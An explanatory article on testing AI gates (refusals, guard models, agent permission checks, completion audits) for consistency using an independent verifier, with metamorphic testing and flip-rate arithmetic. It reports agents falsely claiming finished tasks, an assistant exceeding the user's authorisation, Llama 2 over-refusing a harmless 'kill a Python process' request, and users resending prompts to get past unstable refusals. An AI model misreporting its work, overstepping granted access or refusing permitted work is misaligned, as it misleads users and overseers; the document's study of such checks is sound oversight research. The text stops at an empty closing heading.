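# Checking the consistency of gating decisions with an independent verifier

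## Gates, decisions and verifiers

A *gate* is the part of an AI system that decides whether to let something through, and each verdict it returns is a *gating decision*. For example, a chatbot answers a request or refuses it. When an agent (a language model that works on a task by calling tools such as a shell or a mail client) proposes a command, another component runs it or blocks it. People who depend on a gate expect it to treat like cases alike, but most gates judge one case at a time, without comparing verdicts. An independent *verifier*, a separate model or process that checks the gate's decisions instead of making them, can compare them.

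### What a gate decides

A gate can return three verdicts: allow, deny, or defer, which hands the decision to someone else. In *RuntimeTickets*, Gao, Liu and He (2026) built a gate with these three verdicts to control what an agent may send out while using a *skill*, a package of instructions and scripts from a third party. For each outgoing message, the gate checks who receives it, what it carries and how much the run has sent so far. If any condition fails, the gate denies the message. If none fails but a fact is missing, the gate defers, and the message is held until the host system decides, for instance by asking the user.

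Systems use different names for a gate's decisions. The gate in *FinVerify* (2026), which checks financial agents' claims, returns accept, reject or abstain. It abstains when it has proved no violation but a required check could not finish. *ZeroGate* (2026) uses execute, deny and review. Anthropic documents allow, deny and ask rules for its coding agent Claude Code, which checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules. It stops at the first match, so a broad prohibition overrides a narrower permission.

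If a gate cannot reach a verdict and does not defer, its default behavior may amount to an allow that nobody decided on. *CURA* (2026) describes a gate that screens out impossible tasks before a computer-using agent starts on them. On 14 tasks, that gate used up its 20-turn budget and defaulted to "feasible". A gate is *fail-closed* if it withholds permission whenever it lacks an answer, as the gate of Gao and colleagues does.

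In the simplest arrangement, the gate is the model itself, as when a chatbot declines to explain how to get into a neighbour's email account. No separate component makes that decision, and there may be no written rule behind it. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (Mittal, 2026) points out that models learn safety policies in training without anyone specifying them formally. A *guard model* is a separate classifier that labels text safe or unsafe. Examples include Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and Granite Guardian, all tested in *Guarding the Meaning* (2025). If a user pastes in a threat against a colleague, the guard labels it unsafe, and the surrounding system can block it.

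For agents, gating decisions apply to actions. For example, when an agent proposes to push code to a shared repository, a permission check determines whether the command can run before it is executed. In Claude Code, the program rather than the model enforces the permission rules, so prompt instructions can change what the agent attempts but not what the rules permit.

The remaining common gate comes at the end of a task, when the agent claims to have finished. These claims are poor evidence, since 64 of the 71 failed runs in *CURA* ended with a claim of success. *Coati* (2026), a system for operating phone apps, therefore audits each claim before accepting it, but two of its runs show that the audit can accept incomplete work and reject correct work. In one, the agent had to hide every listing marked "Sold". It hid one of six and said it was done, and the audit accepted the claim because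 the other five were below the visible part of the final screen. In another run of a similar repetitive task, the agent did everything correctly, but the audit rejected the result three times because no single screen could show all six items.

### An office agent with a two-part rule

Suppose a company lets its office agent send a file outside the company only if the user named the recipient and the file holds no customer data. On Monday a user writes, "Send the Q3 summary to Dana at Acme." The gate allows the send because the user named a recipient and the file contains aggregate figures. On Thursday another user writes, "Dana at Acme needs the Q3 summary, pass it on." The gate denies the send, giving as its reason that the user reported someone's need but didn't state who should receive the file.

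The two verdicts can't both be right, because the file, the recipient and the rule are the same, and either both users named Dana or neither did. A manager who reviewed only one of the cases would find its verdict defensible. Monday's would look like a correct application of the rule, and Thursday's would look like caution about guessing the recipient.

Gao and colleagues' gate could not make this mistake, because it checks the recipient and contents of a send, not the text that led to it. But the office agent's rule depends on what the user said, so something has to interpret the user's sentence, and the two verdicts differ on that interpretation.

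The pair is invented, and a strong gate may well handle it. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) tested 19 guards that judge an agent's tool calls. They reworded the English requests in six ways and compared the resulting changes of verdict with those that followed a meaningless change of spacing. Rewording changed the verdict at most 1.4 percentage points more often than the spacing change did for any general-purpose guard. Translating the request had a larger effect on most of the smaller guards and almost none on the frontier guards. The text-screening guard models in *Guarding the Meaning* were much more sensitive to paraphrase. How often a real gate would give different verdicts on Monday and Thursday therefore depends heavily on the gate.

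### What makes something a verifier

A verifier checks the decisions that a gate makes about individual cases. For the office agent, the gate decides whether a file may go to Dana, and the verifier checks whether Monday's and Thursday's verdicts can both be correct under the company's rule. Mittal ran a check of this kind on four models, which extracted each model's own account of what it refuses, turned it into formal rules, and compared the rules with the model's behaviour on harmful prompts in 45 categories. Models whose accounts described refusal as absolute often complied with these prompts.

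Many authors use "verifier" for a gate, so the word in a paper's title or diagram doesn't establish which of the two a component is. *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (Nguyen and Tran, 2026) describes an "admission verifier" that reads the evidence for a finished task and decides whether to accept the claim that the task is complete. This component is a gate because it judges the claim. The system also has a background checker, which is closer to a verifier because it audits whether the preconditions for acceptance held and cannot block anything.

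Running a gate on a different model, or asking it twice, does not make it a verifier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a separate classifier that handles approvals and reconsiders whatever it flags at first, but both steps judge the pending action, not the classifier's past verdicts. A second opinion from another vendor's model has the same limitation. If that model also allows Monday's send, the company has learnt something about that send, but not what its gate will do on Thursday.

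An accuracy benchmark is closer to a verifier, since it examines a gate's decisions in bulk. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) tested 21 open-weight models on four safety benchmarks and counted how often each refused harmless requests and complied with harmful ones. Such a count requires every case to be labelled with the right verdict. A verifier can often work without labels, using only a reason to think that two cases deserve the same verdict, or a record from which to work the verdict out again. This mattered in Demirkiran and Ernstberger's tests, where three of the guards judged an agent's whole history up to the current action but the labels applied to single steps. The error rates for those guards are therefore hard to interpret. The counts of changed verdicts don't have this problem, because they compare each guard with itself.

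If a gate decides the same case differently on Monday and Thursday, a verifier without an answer key can show that one verdict is wrong, but not which one. Worse, it will find no contradictions in a gate that allows everything. None of the several kinds of consistency guarantees a correct decision, so a verifier can supplement an accuracy benchmark but not replace it.

The verifier's standard of comparison must also come from a source other than the verdict being checked. In *ZeroGate*'s design, a fast gate is supposed to agree with a slower, fuller review. *ZeroGate* notes that this agreement would be circular if the designers defined the right answer as whatever the fast gate returns.

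### When a verifier can act

A verifier can check a decision before it takes effect, review the records afterwards, or periodically send the gate test cases. The choice affects what the verifier can see and how much harm it can still prevent.

A verifier can check an allow verdict while the action is still pending. *Runtime Authorization Consistency Checking for MCP-based Agentic Workflows* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant with standing access to a user's calendar, email and messages. The user asks it only to find free meeting slots. The assistant reads the calendar, then searches the user's email for context, then messages a colleague to reschedule. Ordinary access control admits each of these calls, but together they go well beyond what the user authorised. The paper's checker compares each admitted call with the authority carried forward from earlier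 accepted steps, and blocks the call if it is more permissive. Like a gate, the checker can stop an action, but it examines a permission already given, in light of the earlier ones.

On the study's own suite of 1,248 workflows, the checker caught all 1,008 that it should have blocked, while the best of the simpler methods missed 509. The perfect score is partly due to the suite being written around known patterns of failure. On plans written by a language model, the checker caught 92.8% of the violations and the best alternative caught 68.8%. A check used as a gate also has to be fast, and its mistakes interrupt real work.

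No verifier can recall the Q3 summary once it has been sent. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) accordingly classes sending an email as irreversible. A later check can examine many decisions together, using evidence from more than one place. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a constructed example similar to the office agent, in which a firm states that a person approves every external email. To test the statement for one month, an auditor needs the agent's own log, the list of approvals on the authorisation server, and the mail gateway's list of deliveries. For one email, the agent's log shows a confirmation in the chat window, but the server holds no approval that covers it. That email alone contradicts the firm's policy. For another, the firm lost the server's log for the relevant hour during a storage migration, so nobody can now tell whether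 an approval existed.

A verifier that works from records thus depends on what the system wrote down at the time. A useful record for this purpose is a *decision record*, which holds the facts the gate had, the version of the rule it applied and the verdict it gave. The gate built by Gao and colleagues writes its decision before anything goes out. It also records which layer of rules refused a blocked request, so anyone with the rules and the records can again work out why the request was refused.

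A verifier that uses test cases doesn't need real traffic. Monday's and Thursday's requests might never arrive in the same month, but a tester can write both and send them within a minute. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) kept the case fixed and reworded the rule. In the case, an agent tried to scrape a competitor's prices without checking the site's terms of service. A Claude Haiku model acting as judge called this unsafe when the rule said "must not" and safe when it said "is prohibited from". Tests like these can be very large because the actions are never carried out. Demirkiran and Ernstberger collected 489,000 verdicts without executing any tool calls. However, a test finds conflicts only among the cases somebody thought to write, and only in the gate as it was on the day of the test.

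### Misses and false alarms

A gate or verifier can err in two ways. Its *miss rate* is the share of real faults it lets through, and its *false alarm rate* is the share of sound cases it flags. In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026), an agent worked through 229 retail tasks, and a completion check then accepted or rejected each result.

| | Check rejected | Check accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
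| Result was wrong | 83 | 54 (misses) | 137 |
| Result was correct | 16 (false alarms) | 76 | 92 |

The miss rate is 54 out of 137, or 39%. The false alarm rate is 16 out of 92, or 17%. The two rates have different denominators, which matters when comparing studies. The paper's headline figure for the same check is a "false-pass rate" of 21%, which is lower than the miss rate because it divides by all 229 tasks and leaves out six misses in which the agent had not claimed to be finished.

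It is easy to make a gate's false-accept rate or false-reject rate perfect if the other is ignored. *Bounded Loops* (2026) observes that a gate which rejects everything never accepts a defect but is worthless. Accepting everything avoids refusing good work, but is worse because the gate then certifies broken results as complete. Real checkers can err toward accepting too much. In *TeamBench* (2026), models checking other models' work rejected only 6.6% of the valid work but accepted 49.4% of the incomplete work.

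The term "false positive" is ambiguous here because authors use it for opposite errors. In *CANDID* (2026), it means that a completion gate accepted a task that had failed, which is a miss. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) also uses it for a miss, in which a checker accepts a wrong answer. *When Verification Fails* (2026) uses it for a correct solution that the verifier rejected, and Anthropic uses it for harmless actions that its classifier blocked, both of which are false alarms. Related terms such as "specificity" need the same care. *CANDID* reports a specificity of 26.3% for its gate and 15.2% for a rival, which under its definitions correspond to miss rates of 73.7% and 84.8%.

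A verifier looks for the gate's bad decisions, which may be rare. Say the office agent's verifier examines 1,000 pairs of requests that deserve the same verdict, and the gate has given different verdicts within 20 of them. The verifier reports 15 of the 20, a miss rate of 25%, and wrongly flags 49 of the other 980, a false alarm rate of 5%. Someone then has to read 64 reports, of which 49 are mistaken. Nguyen and Tran saw a much higher share of mistaken flags. Their background checker flagged 518 cases in an internal evaluation and was right about two of them, and they did not give it the power to block.

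## What it means for gating decisions to be consistent

A gate can be consistent in one respect and inconsistent in another, so anyone who calls it consistent has to specify what two cases have in common and how their verdicts should relate. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) state the general requirement that when inputs are related in a given way, the right answers to them must be related in a corresponding way. For example, a forecaster who gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If a model's answers break the required relation, at least one of them is wrong.

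### Six kinds of consistency

*Repeatability* means that the gate returns the same verdict whenever it gets the same case. If Monday's user sends the same message again with the same file, the office agent's gate should allow it again. Language models can fail even this requirement because they usually generate words partly at random. OpenAI's models varied somewhat even when Fluri and colleagues set the randomness to zero.

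*Invariance* means that the verdict stays the same when an irrelevant detail changes. For the office agent, such details include the day of the week and the phrasing of the request. Fluri and colleagues tested invariance on Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far better than any human. Rotating or mirroring a board with no pawns and no castling rights makes no difference to the game, but it sometimes changed the engine's estimate of the winning chances by as much as 69%.

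A gate that isn't repeatable will also flip on reworded cases, for reasons unrelated to the wording. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* therefore subtracts the flip rate on identical reruns from the flip rate on rewordings and calls the difference the excess flip rate. Without the subtraction, GPT-5.4-mini would have looked like the least stable judge in the study, although most of its flips were its usual variation between reruns.

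*Ordering* means the gate never treats a strictly riskier case more leniently. If the office agent's gate refuses to send a file with ten customer names in it, it must not allow the same file with a thousand. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, to decide bail for 1,560 suspects, then made each criminal record clearly better or worse. For 78 suspects, the model denied bail on the original record and granted it on a worse one. Ordering also applies to rules, since loosening a rule should not turn an allow into a deny. When *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, five judges changed a total of 516 verdicts, 515 of them from unsafe to safe.

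*Conformity* means that the verdict follows from a written rule and the facts of the case. In *Escaping the Agreement Trap*, O'Herlihy and Català (2026) define this for Reddit moderation, where a decision is defensible if it can be inferred from the post, the written rules and the community's precedents alone. The office agent's gate would fail this test if it denied a send because the quarter had not closed, since the company's rule does not mention the quarter. A program that applies written conditions mechanically is likely to pass. Metere points out that two operators who run the same policy on the same requests will get the same decisions.

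Some gates write out their reasoning before they decide, and their *reasoning and verdict* should agree. *ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) requires the reasoning to apply the policy correctly and the verdict to follow from the reasoning. The office agent's gate would break the second requirement if it wrote that the user had named Dana and that the file held no customer data, but then denied the send.

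*Stability across versions* means that a case keeps its verdict when the company updates the model or edits the rule, unless the company intended the edit to change it. If a new model went live on Wednesday, that might explain why the gate allowed Monday's send and denied Thursday's, but it would not justify the difference, because the rule stayed the same. Test results for one version may also not hold for another. Among the smaller judges in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, GPT-5.4-mini had the lowest excess flip rate under one policy and the highest under another.

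### What a flip proves

Suppose that two matched cases have the same right answer and that the gate can only allow or deny. If the gate gives different verdicts, exactly one is wrong, but if it gives the same verdict in both cases, either both are right or both are wrong.

| Verdicts on the pair | Errors if "allow" is right | Errors if "deny" is right |
|---|---|---|
| Allow, allow | 0 | 2 |
| Allow, deny | 1 | 1 |
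| Deny, deny | 2 | 0 |

A flip contains exactly one error, whichever answer is right. Let *N* be the number of pairs, *F* the number of flips, and *B* the number of pairs in which the gate gave the same wrong verdict twice. The gate has then made *F* + 2*B* errors in 2*N* decisions, so

error rate = (*F* + 2*B*) / 2*N* = ½ × flip rate + *B*/*N*.

Since *B* can't be negative, the error rate is at least half the flip rate. With 1,000 pairs and 80 flips, at least 80 of the 2,000 decisions are wrong, which is 4%. The flips don't show which 80 these are or how many other errors there are. The remaining 920 pairs could contain from 0 to 1,840 errors, so the error rate could be anywhere from 4% to 96%.

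The 4% is also an average over both halves of the test. If the gate made all 80 errors on the reworded requests, its error rate would be 8% on those and zero on the originals.

The bound still holds if the gate can also defer, provided that only one of the three verdicts is right. If the right verdict was to deny, an allow and a defer are both errors, so each flip contains at least one error instead of exactly one. The bound fails if the company accepts deferral whenever the gate is unsure, because allowing Monday's send and asking a manager about Thursday's could then both be fine.

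Ordering violations work in much the same way. If a model denies bail on one record and grants it on a worse one, at least one of those decisions was wrong, whatever the right standard for bail is. The 78 suspects therefore account for at least 78 wrong decisions.

Some published flip rates count sets larger than pairs, so halving them gives the wrong answer. *Guarding the Meaning* groups a response with a set of paraphrases and counts a flip if at least one paraphrase gets a different label from the original. Suppose each set has ten members and half of the sets contain a flip. One wrong decision in ten is enough to cause a flip, so the test proves only that at least 5% of the decisions are wrong, whereas halving the flip rate would give 25%.

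The bound also applies only to the cases in the test, which may differ from those the gate ordinarily handles. Fluri and colleagues first looked for inconsistent chess evaluations by generating positions at random, then used a search algorithm that repeatedly altered positions to increase the inconsistency. The search found up to nine times as many of the larger inconsistencies as random generation did. A deliberate search is a good way to find faults, but its flip rate is weak evidence of how often users will encounter them.

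### Consistency without correctness

If a test finds no flips, the formula reduces to *B*/*N*, which can be anything from zero to 100%. A gate that allows everything treats all cases alike, so it is repeatable and invariant, and it is never more lenient with a riskier case. It also passes a version check as long as it keeps allowing everything.

In Metere's experiments, a gate like this approved every irreversible action proposed by agents whose instructions biased them toward destructive actions on a set of files. Metere then checked whether the log of approved actions matched what had happened to the files. It matched in all 5,400 runs without a planted fault, and the check caught every planted fault, such as a change made without going through the gate. But the check only compares the log with what happened, so an accurate log of bad approvals passes. Metere calls the criterion "correctness"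 but states that it does not cover the content of what an agent writes.

Training a gate for consistency can push it toward "safe" verdicts. *Guarding the Meaning* describes a method that trains a guard model to give every paraphrase the average score of its group. This often produced the lowest flip rates of the three methods in the study, apparently because it moved scores toward "safe" across the board. Accuracy on a labelled benchmark fell by about 0.7% on average for the larger guards and 1.3% for the smaller ones. Another method, which kept outliers in either direction from pulling the target away from most of the scores, reduced flips and raised average accuracy. Consistency and correctness can therefore improve together, but a tester who measured only flips might have chosen the averaging method despite its loss of accuracy.

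A partial remedy is to include cases where the verdict should change. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* notes that a judge ignoring its policy will pass any test that rewords the policy. But that judge will fail a test that makes the policy stricter, because its verdicts won't change. A gate that allows everything will fail for the same reason.

Conformity is a stronger requirement, because a gate that allows everything breaks any rule that forbids something. But a gate that conforms to its rule can still make bad decisions, since the rule itself may be bad. For example, the office agent's rule allows an unreleased product plan to go to a competitor if the user names the competitor and the plan contains no customer data. Decisions that agree with a human's may also fail to conform to the rules. In O'Herlihy and Català's random sample of Reddit decisions, about 6% matched the human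 moderator's verdict even though the auditing model found no rule that supported them.

### Cases that strain the definitions

Suppose a third user copies Monday's message word for word on Friday, but the attached summary now includes a sheet of customer names. The gate should deny this request. A tester who matched cases by the text of the request would record a flip, even though the gate was correct. Fluri and colleagues checked their machine-written paraphrases by hand for this reason, and they warn that some may still describe different events.

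*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* used three annotators to compare each reworded policy with the original on six points: the strength of the obligations, the scope, the exceptions, the burden of proof, the default verdict, and the implied level of risk. A rewording counted as equivalent only if all three annotators found all six unchanged, and 97% passed at the first attempt. Moving the exceptions to the front of a policy may still change which obligation stands out, so the paper reports its count of unreasonable flips only as an upper limit.

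A rule may also change between two decisions. If the company bans unpublished financial figures on Wednesday, the gate can be right both to allow them on Monday and to deny them on Thursday. A verifier has to judge each verdict by the version of the rule in force at the time, or run both cases under one version. This is easy enough when the gate reads its rule from a file, but harder when it learned its policy in training. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, studied the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. They note that the document and the models change on separate schedules, and that the version behind any given model is unknown. A rule change can justify different verdicts only in cases it affects. If Wednesday's ban concerns financial figures, the gate's verdict on a staff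 rota should be the same before and after.

Sometimes either verdict is defensible. If the Q3 summary mentions that "one retailer in Leeds" accounted for 40% of sales, reasonable people could disagree about whether that is customer data. When the verdict flips on such a case, neither verdict is an error, so the half-the-flip-rate bound doesn't apply. If 50 of the 80 flips in the earlier example fall on borderline pairs, the remaining flips establish only that at least 30 of the 2,000 decisions, or 1.5%, were wrong.

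Borderline cases seem to be common in moderation. O'Herlihy and Català had a model audit Reddit decisions against the written rules and compute an "ambiguity index" from a check on the inverse of each decision. The index was 18.3% in a random sample and 24.9% in a sample with more contested cases. When they audited 37,286 decisions under successively more detailed versions of the same community's rules, the index fell by 10.8 percentage points, so some of the ambiguity came from how little the rules specified. These figures depend on one fairly small model's reading of the rules, but people find such cases hard too. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), annotators compared two models' conflicting decisions about content under the policy of the social network Bluesky. The annotators' agreement on which decision was better, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.27, where 0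 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

If a case counted as borderline whenever the gate changed its decision, every flip would be excused. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* avoids this by using cases that people had already labelled under both a strict and a lenient standard, and treating a case as borderline if the two labels differed. By that measure, 18% to 43% of the judges' flips occurred on clear cases under equivalent wordings.

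A gate may also randomise on purpose. Suppose the company sends 5% of permitted messages to a manager as a spot check, and the draw falls on Thursday's message but not on Monday's. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed a definition of fair classification that handles this. Their principle is that similar individuals should receive similar treatment, with similarity defined for the task at hand. The formal version, which *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) quotes, compares the probabilities of the outcomes instead of the outcomes themselves:

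*D*(*M*(*x*), *M*(*y*)) ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*).

Here *d* measures how different two cases are, *M* gives the probability of each verdict, and *D* measures how much those probabilities differ between the two cases. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) applies the condition to a sample of job applicants and marks the pairs whose probabilities differ by more than the applicants do. Matched cases have a distance of zero, so their probabilities must be equal. The office agent's gate meets the condition if Monday's and Thursday's messages each had a 5% chance of a spot check.

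A verifier can't test this with one pair, because two identical messages will receive different treatment 9.5% of the time (2 × 0.05 × 0.95) even when the gate is working as designed. The verifier has to run each kind of request many times and compare the frequencies. If 5% of the direct instructions go to the manager and 20% of the indirect ones do, the gate is inconsistent. Deliberate spot checks don't justify verdicts that vary because of how a model generates text, since no company rule provides for that variation.

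The written rules may contradict each other. For example, the company might add a second rule that tells the gate to send regulators any file on the day they request it. If a regulator then requests a file that contains customer data, the new rule requires the gate to send it and the original rule forbids it, so neither allowing nor denying the request follows both rules. A gate that denies every such request is repeatable, but it breaks the new rule each time.

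Xie and colleagues call two rules inconsistent if they have the same level of authority and some possible situation triggers both but allows no behaviour that satisfies both, even after taking into account the surrounding exceptions and examples. The rules must have equal authority because a ranking would settle the conflict. If the company put its ban on customer data above the regulator rule, for example, the gate should deny. The Model Spec has one rule against changing parts of a text that the user didn't ask the model to change, and another that code meant for use should normally run without syntax errors. If a user supplies code with a syntax error, asks for explanatory comments and wants only code in reply, the model has to break one of these rules.

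Xie and colleagues extracted 405 rules from the Model Spec and had a language model search groups of related rules for contradictions. The model reported 13, and a manual check confirmed five. OpenAI's developers responded positively and began internal discussions. The Model Spec may contain more contradictions, because the search covered only those groups and the model could have missed some.

Comparing how different models behave is a less direct way to find such faults. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) used more than 300,000 scenarios that forced a choice between values, and found violations of the specification 5 to 13 times as often where twelve leading models disagreed strongly. Disagreement therefore helps show where to look. But as Xie and colleagues argue, models can disagree because of their training even when the text is sound,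 and they can all resolve a real contradiction in the same way, leaving no disagreement to find. Consistent decisions by a gate are therefore not evidence that its rules are consistent.

### The objection from context

A critic could object that checking for consistency rewards uniformity, when good decisions depend on context. O'Herlihy and Català defend vague rules on similar grounds. They write that Reddit deliberately leaves its rules elastic so that moderators can use judgement in situations nobody foresaw, and that very specific rules can create loopholes. A verifier that penalised every difference between verdicts would push a gate toward crude rules. Suppose that Thursday's user had just received a message from an unknown address asking for the summary. Caution would then be sensible, and it would be wrong to treat the request exactly like Monday's.

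Consistency requires the same verdict for matched requests, which agree in the facts relevant to the decision but can differ in everything else. The objection is right about uniformity, but consistency doesn't require the same verdict for requests that merely look alike. The message from the unknown address is a relevant fact, so the two requests don't match and a verifier has no reason to expect the same verdict. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) links Aristotle's idea of "justice as consistency" to the principle of treating similar people similarly, and adds that what counts as similar can depend on the setting.

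No two requests are identical, so someone who wants to defend a gate can always find a difference afterwards and call it relevant. The company therefore has to settle which facts count before anyone sees the verdicts. If the reason given for a flip relies on a fact outside that list, it doesn't excuse the flip. The company may decide the reason was good and add the fact to its rule, but the new rule applies only to later decisions.

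Someone still has to choose the relevant facts, and a verifier can't do this by comparing verdicts. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) calls the similarity of two people an "essentially contested construct" and argues that any practical measure of it will probably leave out part of what matters. It also criticises Dwork and colleagues for suggesting that society could agree on a best available approximation. *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (2019) accepts that the value of the principle depends on the measure of similarity. It proposes asking a fair-minded human arbiter a limited number of questions about who resembles whom, and building a measure from the answers. This makes the arbiter's judgement explicit and extends it to more cases, but the measure still depends on that judgement.

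Similarity is easier to define between two requests to send a file than between two people, but it can still be difficult. The office agent's rule does not mention who is asking. A verifier that pairs a request from the finance director with the same request from an intern treats seniority as irrelevant, and will report a flip if the gate allows one and denies the other. Whether the flip is a fault depends on whether the company intended the rule to apply regardless of seniority, which only the company can answer.

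## Testing a gate with matched cases

Once a company has decided which facts matter, a tester can write pairs of requests that share those facts, send both requests in each pair to the gate, and compare the verdicts. The method comes from software engineering, where testers used it on programs whose output nobody could check directly.

### Origins in software testing

Testers usually compare a program's output with the correct answer, but for some programs nobody has the correct answer. In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) describe a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. In a large network, a person can't easily tell whether a route is the shortest. But if every link works in both directions, the shortest distance from A to B must equal that from B to A. The tester can run the program again with the endpoints swapped, and if the distances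 differ, the program has a bug.

A correct answer can also help a tester find a bug. In another example from Chen and colleagues, a faulty program looks up 25 in the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40 and correctly reports that it is in sixth place. When the tester searches for its neighbours, 18 and 40, the program can't find either. Chen and colleagues chose these follow-up inputs with a particular bug in mind. Someone testing a gate can likewise start from a decision that looked correct and vary the details most likely to cause a wrong one, such as whether the user gives an instruction or reports someone's need.

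*Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations* (2022) defines the standard terms. A *metamorphic relation* is a property that must hold across several inputs and their outputs. The original input is the *source test case*, and the input derived from it is the *follow-up test case*.

Fluri and colleagues describe their consistency checks as an instance of metamorphic testing, applied to models whose answers people can't grade. A single violation shows that a model is inconsistent, but for most relations it is hard to prove that there are none.

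The results also depend heavily on the relation. The chess engine Leela scores a position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Fluri and colleagues found that rotating or mirroring a board without pawns changed the score by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases. Making a player's only legal move, which cannot affect the outcome, changed it that much in 6.3% of cases, and swapping the two players' positions did so in only 0.4%. A flip rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester says which relation it measures.

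### The procedure

The steps below use the office agent as the example.

1. Choose a relation and state what it requires of the verdicts. For example, indirect wording must not change the verdict, and adding customer names to a file must never turn a deny into an allow.
2. Generate the variants. Start from a real request, such as "Send the Q3 summary to Dana at Acme," and write versions that change only what the relation permits. A person, a template or a language model can do this.
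3. Have someone else confirm that the cases match, before anyone sees a verdict. Whoever wrote a variant already believes that it is equivalent. The second person or model compares both versions with the company's list of relevant facts.
4. Query the gate in fresh contexts. Each request gets a new session, with the same model version, rule and settings that the company uses in production. In a shared session, the gate could read its first verdict and repeat it.
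5. Measure the repeat-run noise. Send each request several times without changing it, and record how often the verdict differs.
6. Count the flips and their direction, and compare the count with the noise.
7. Have people adjudicate the disputed pairs without telling them what the gate decided. Mix in some pairs that didn't flip, or the adjudicators will know that every pair in front of them did. Discard pairs that turn out to differ in a relevant fact, and report borderline pairs separately.

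When a gate controls an agent's actions, the tester also has to make sure that actions allowed during the test have no real effect, for instance by replacing the mail tool with a dummy. Chen and colleagues raise the same concern about tests that would modify a live database.

A gate that allows everything never changes its verdict, so some of the relations should require a change. XSTest, a benchmark used in *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff*, includes harmless prompts alongside harmful ones with a similar structure. One harmless prompt asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program. Llama 2 refused, saying that it could not help harm a living being "including a Python process". If a tester had only reworded this prompt and kept the word "kill", the model might have refused every version and looked consistent.

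### How often a gate disagrees with itself

Suppose a gate denies a request with probability *p* each time it sees it. On two runs, it can deny and then allow, with probability *p*(1 − *p*), or allow and then deny, with the same probability. It therefore disagrees with itself with probability

2*p*(1 − *p*).

At *p* = 0.9, a tester who runs Monday's request once and Thursday's once will get different verdicts 18% of the time, even if the wording has no effect. This rate is the test's *noise floor*. It falls to 2% at *p* = 0.99 and peaks at 50% when the gate is equally likely to allow or deny.

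The noise floor has to be calculated for each request and then averaged. A gate that always denies nine requests and always allows one other has an overall denial rate of 90%, but its noise floor is zero.

The tester should rerun both versions of a request, not only the original. Let the gate deny the original with probability *p* and the variant with probability *q*. The chance of a flip between single runs is *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*), and the average noise floor of the two versions is *p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*). Subtracting the second from the first leaves

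(*p* − *q*)².

The difference between the flip rate and the noise floor is zero exactly when the rewording doesn't change the probabilities. But it can be small even when the wording matters a lot. If a rewording lowers the chance of a denial from 90% to 70%, the gate allows three times as often, but the flip rate is only 4 percentage points above the noise floor (34% against 30%). With enough runs, comparing the two denial rates directly is better.

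Another option is to run each version five times and compare the majority verdicts. At *p* = 0.9, two such majorities disagree only 1.7% of the time. This makes the effect of wording easier to see, but it hides noise that users will encounter, because a gate in production usually decides once.

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measured this kind of noise in the refusals of four small open-weight models from 2024 and 2025. Each model answered 876 harmful prompts 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses words, and at zero it should always choose the most likely one. Another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labeled each response as refusing, partly complying or complying. A prompt counted as a flip if its label changed at least once.

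| Model | Flips at temperature 0 (5 runs) | Flips at temperature 1 (5 runs) | Flips over all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% | 27.7% |

These figures are higher than flip rates for pairs would be, because a single differing label in a set counts as a flip. A gate with two verdicts and *p* = 0.9 shows at least one disagreement in 41% of sets of five runs and 88% of sets of twenty. The middle label, partial compliance, also adds flips. The average flip rate over the four models was 24.9% with three labels, 17.8% when partial compliance counted as compliance, and 11.4% when it counted as refusal.

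The instability was concentrated in unclear cases. Larsen classed 112 requests by keyword as being about copyright, and 89.3% of them were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 labels agreed. None of the 15 requests about self-harm were unstable. Many of the copyright flips may therefore involve cases where either verdict is defensible. Still, users can exploit instability by resending a request. Among prompts that got at least one compliant response, the median expected number of attempts before the model complied was two.

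Some of the flips came from the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which decides whether each response is a refusal. Larsen isolated this error by looking at prompts for which a model had produced exactly the same text all five times at temperature zero, so any change of label must come from the judge. The judge gave mixed labels for one of 643 such prompts for Llama 3.1 and nine of 154 for Qwen 2.5. Those nine make up 11% of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at temperature zero.

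The true share is probably higher, because this check doesn't cover prompts whose responses varied. If the judge was equally inconsistent on all 876 prompts, it would have given about 50 of them mixed labels even if the model's responses to each prompt had been identical. The judge ran at its default temperature of 1, so a lower setting might have reduced the problem. A guard model that directly returns "safe" or "unsafe" avoids it, since no second model has to interpret the verdict.

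### What a test with no flips rules out

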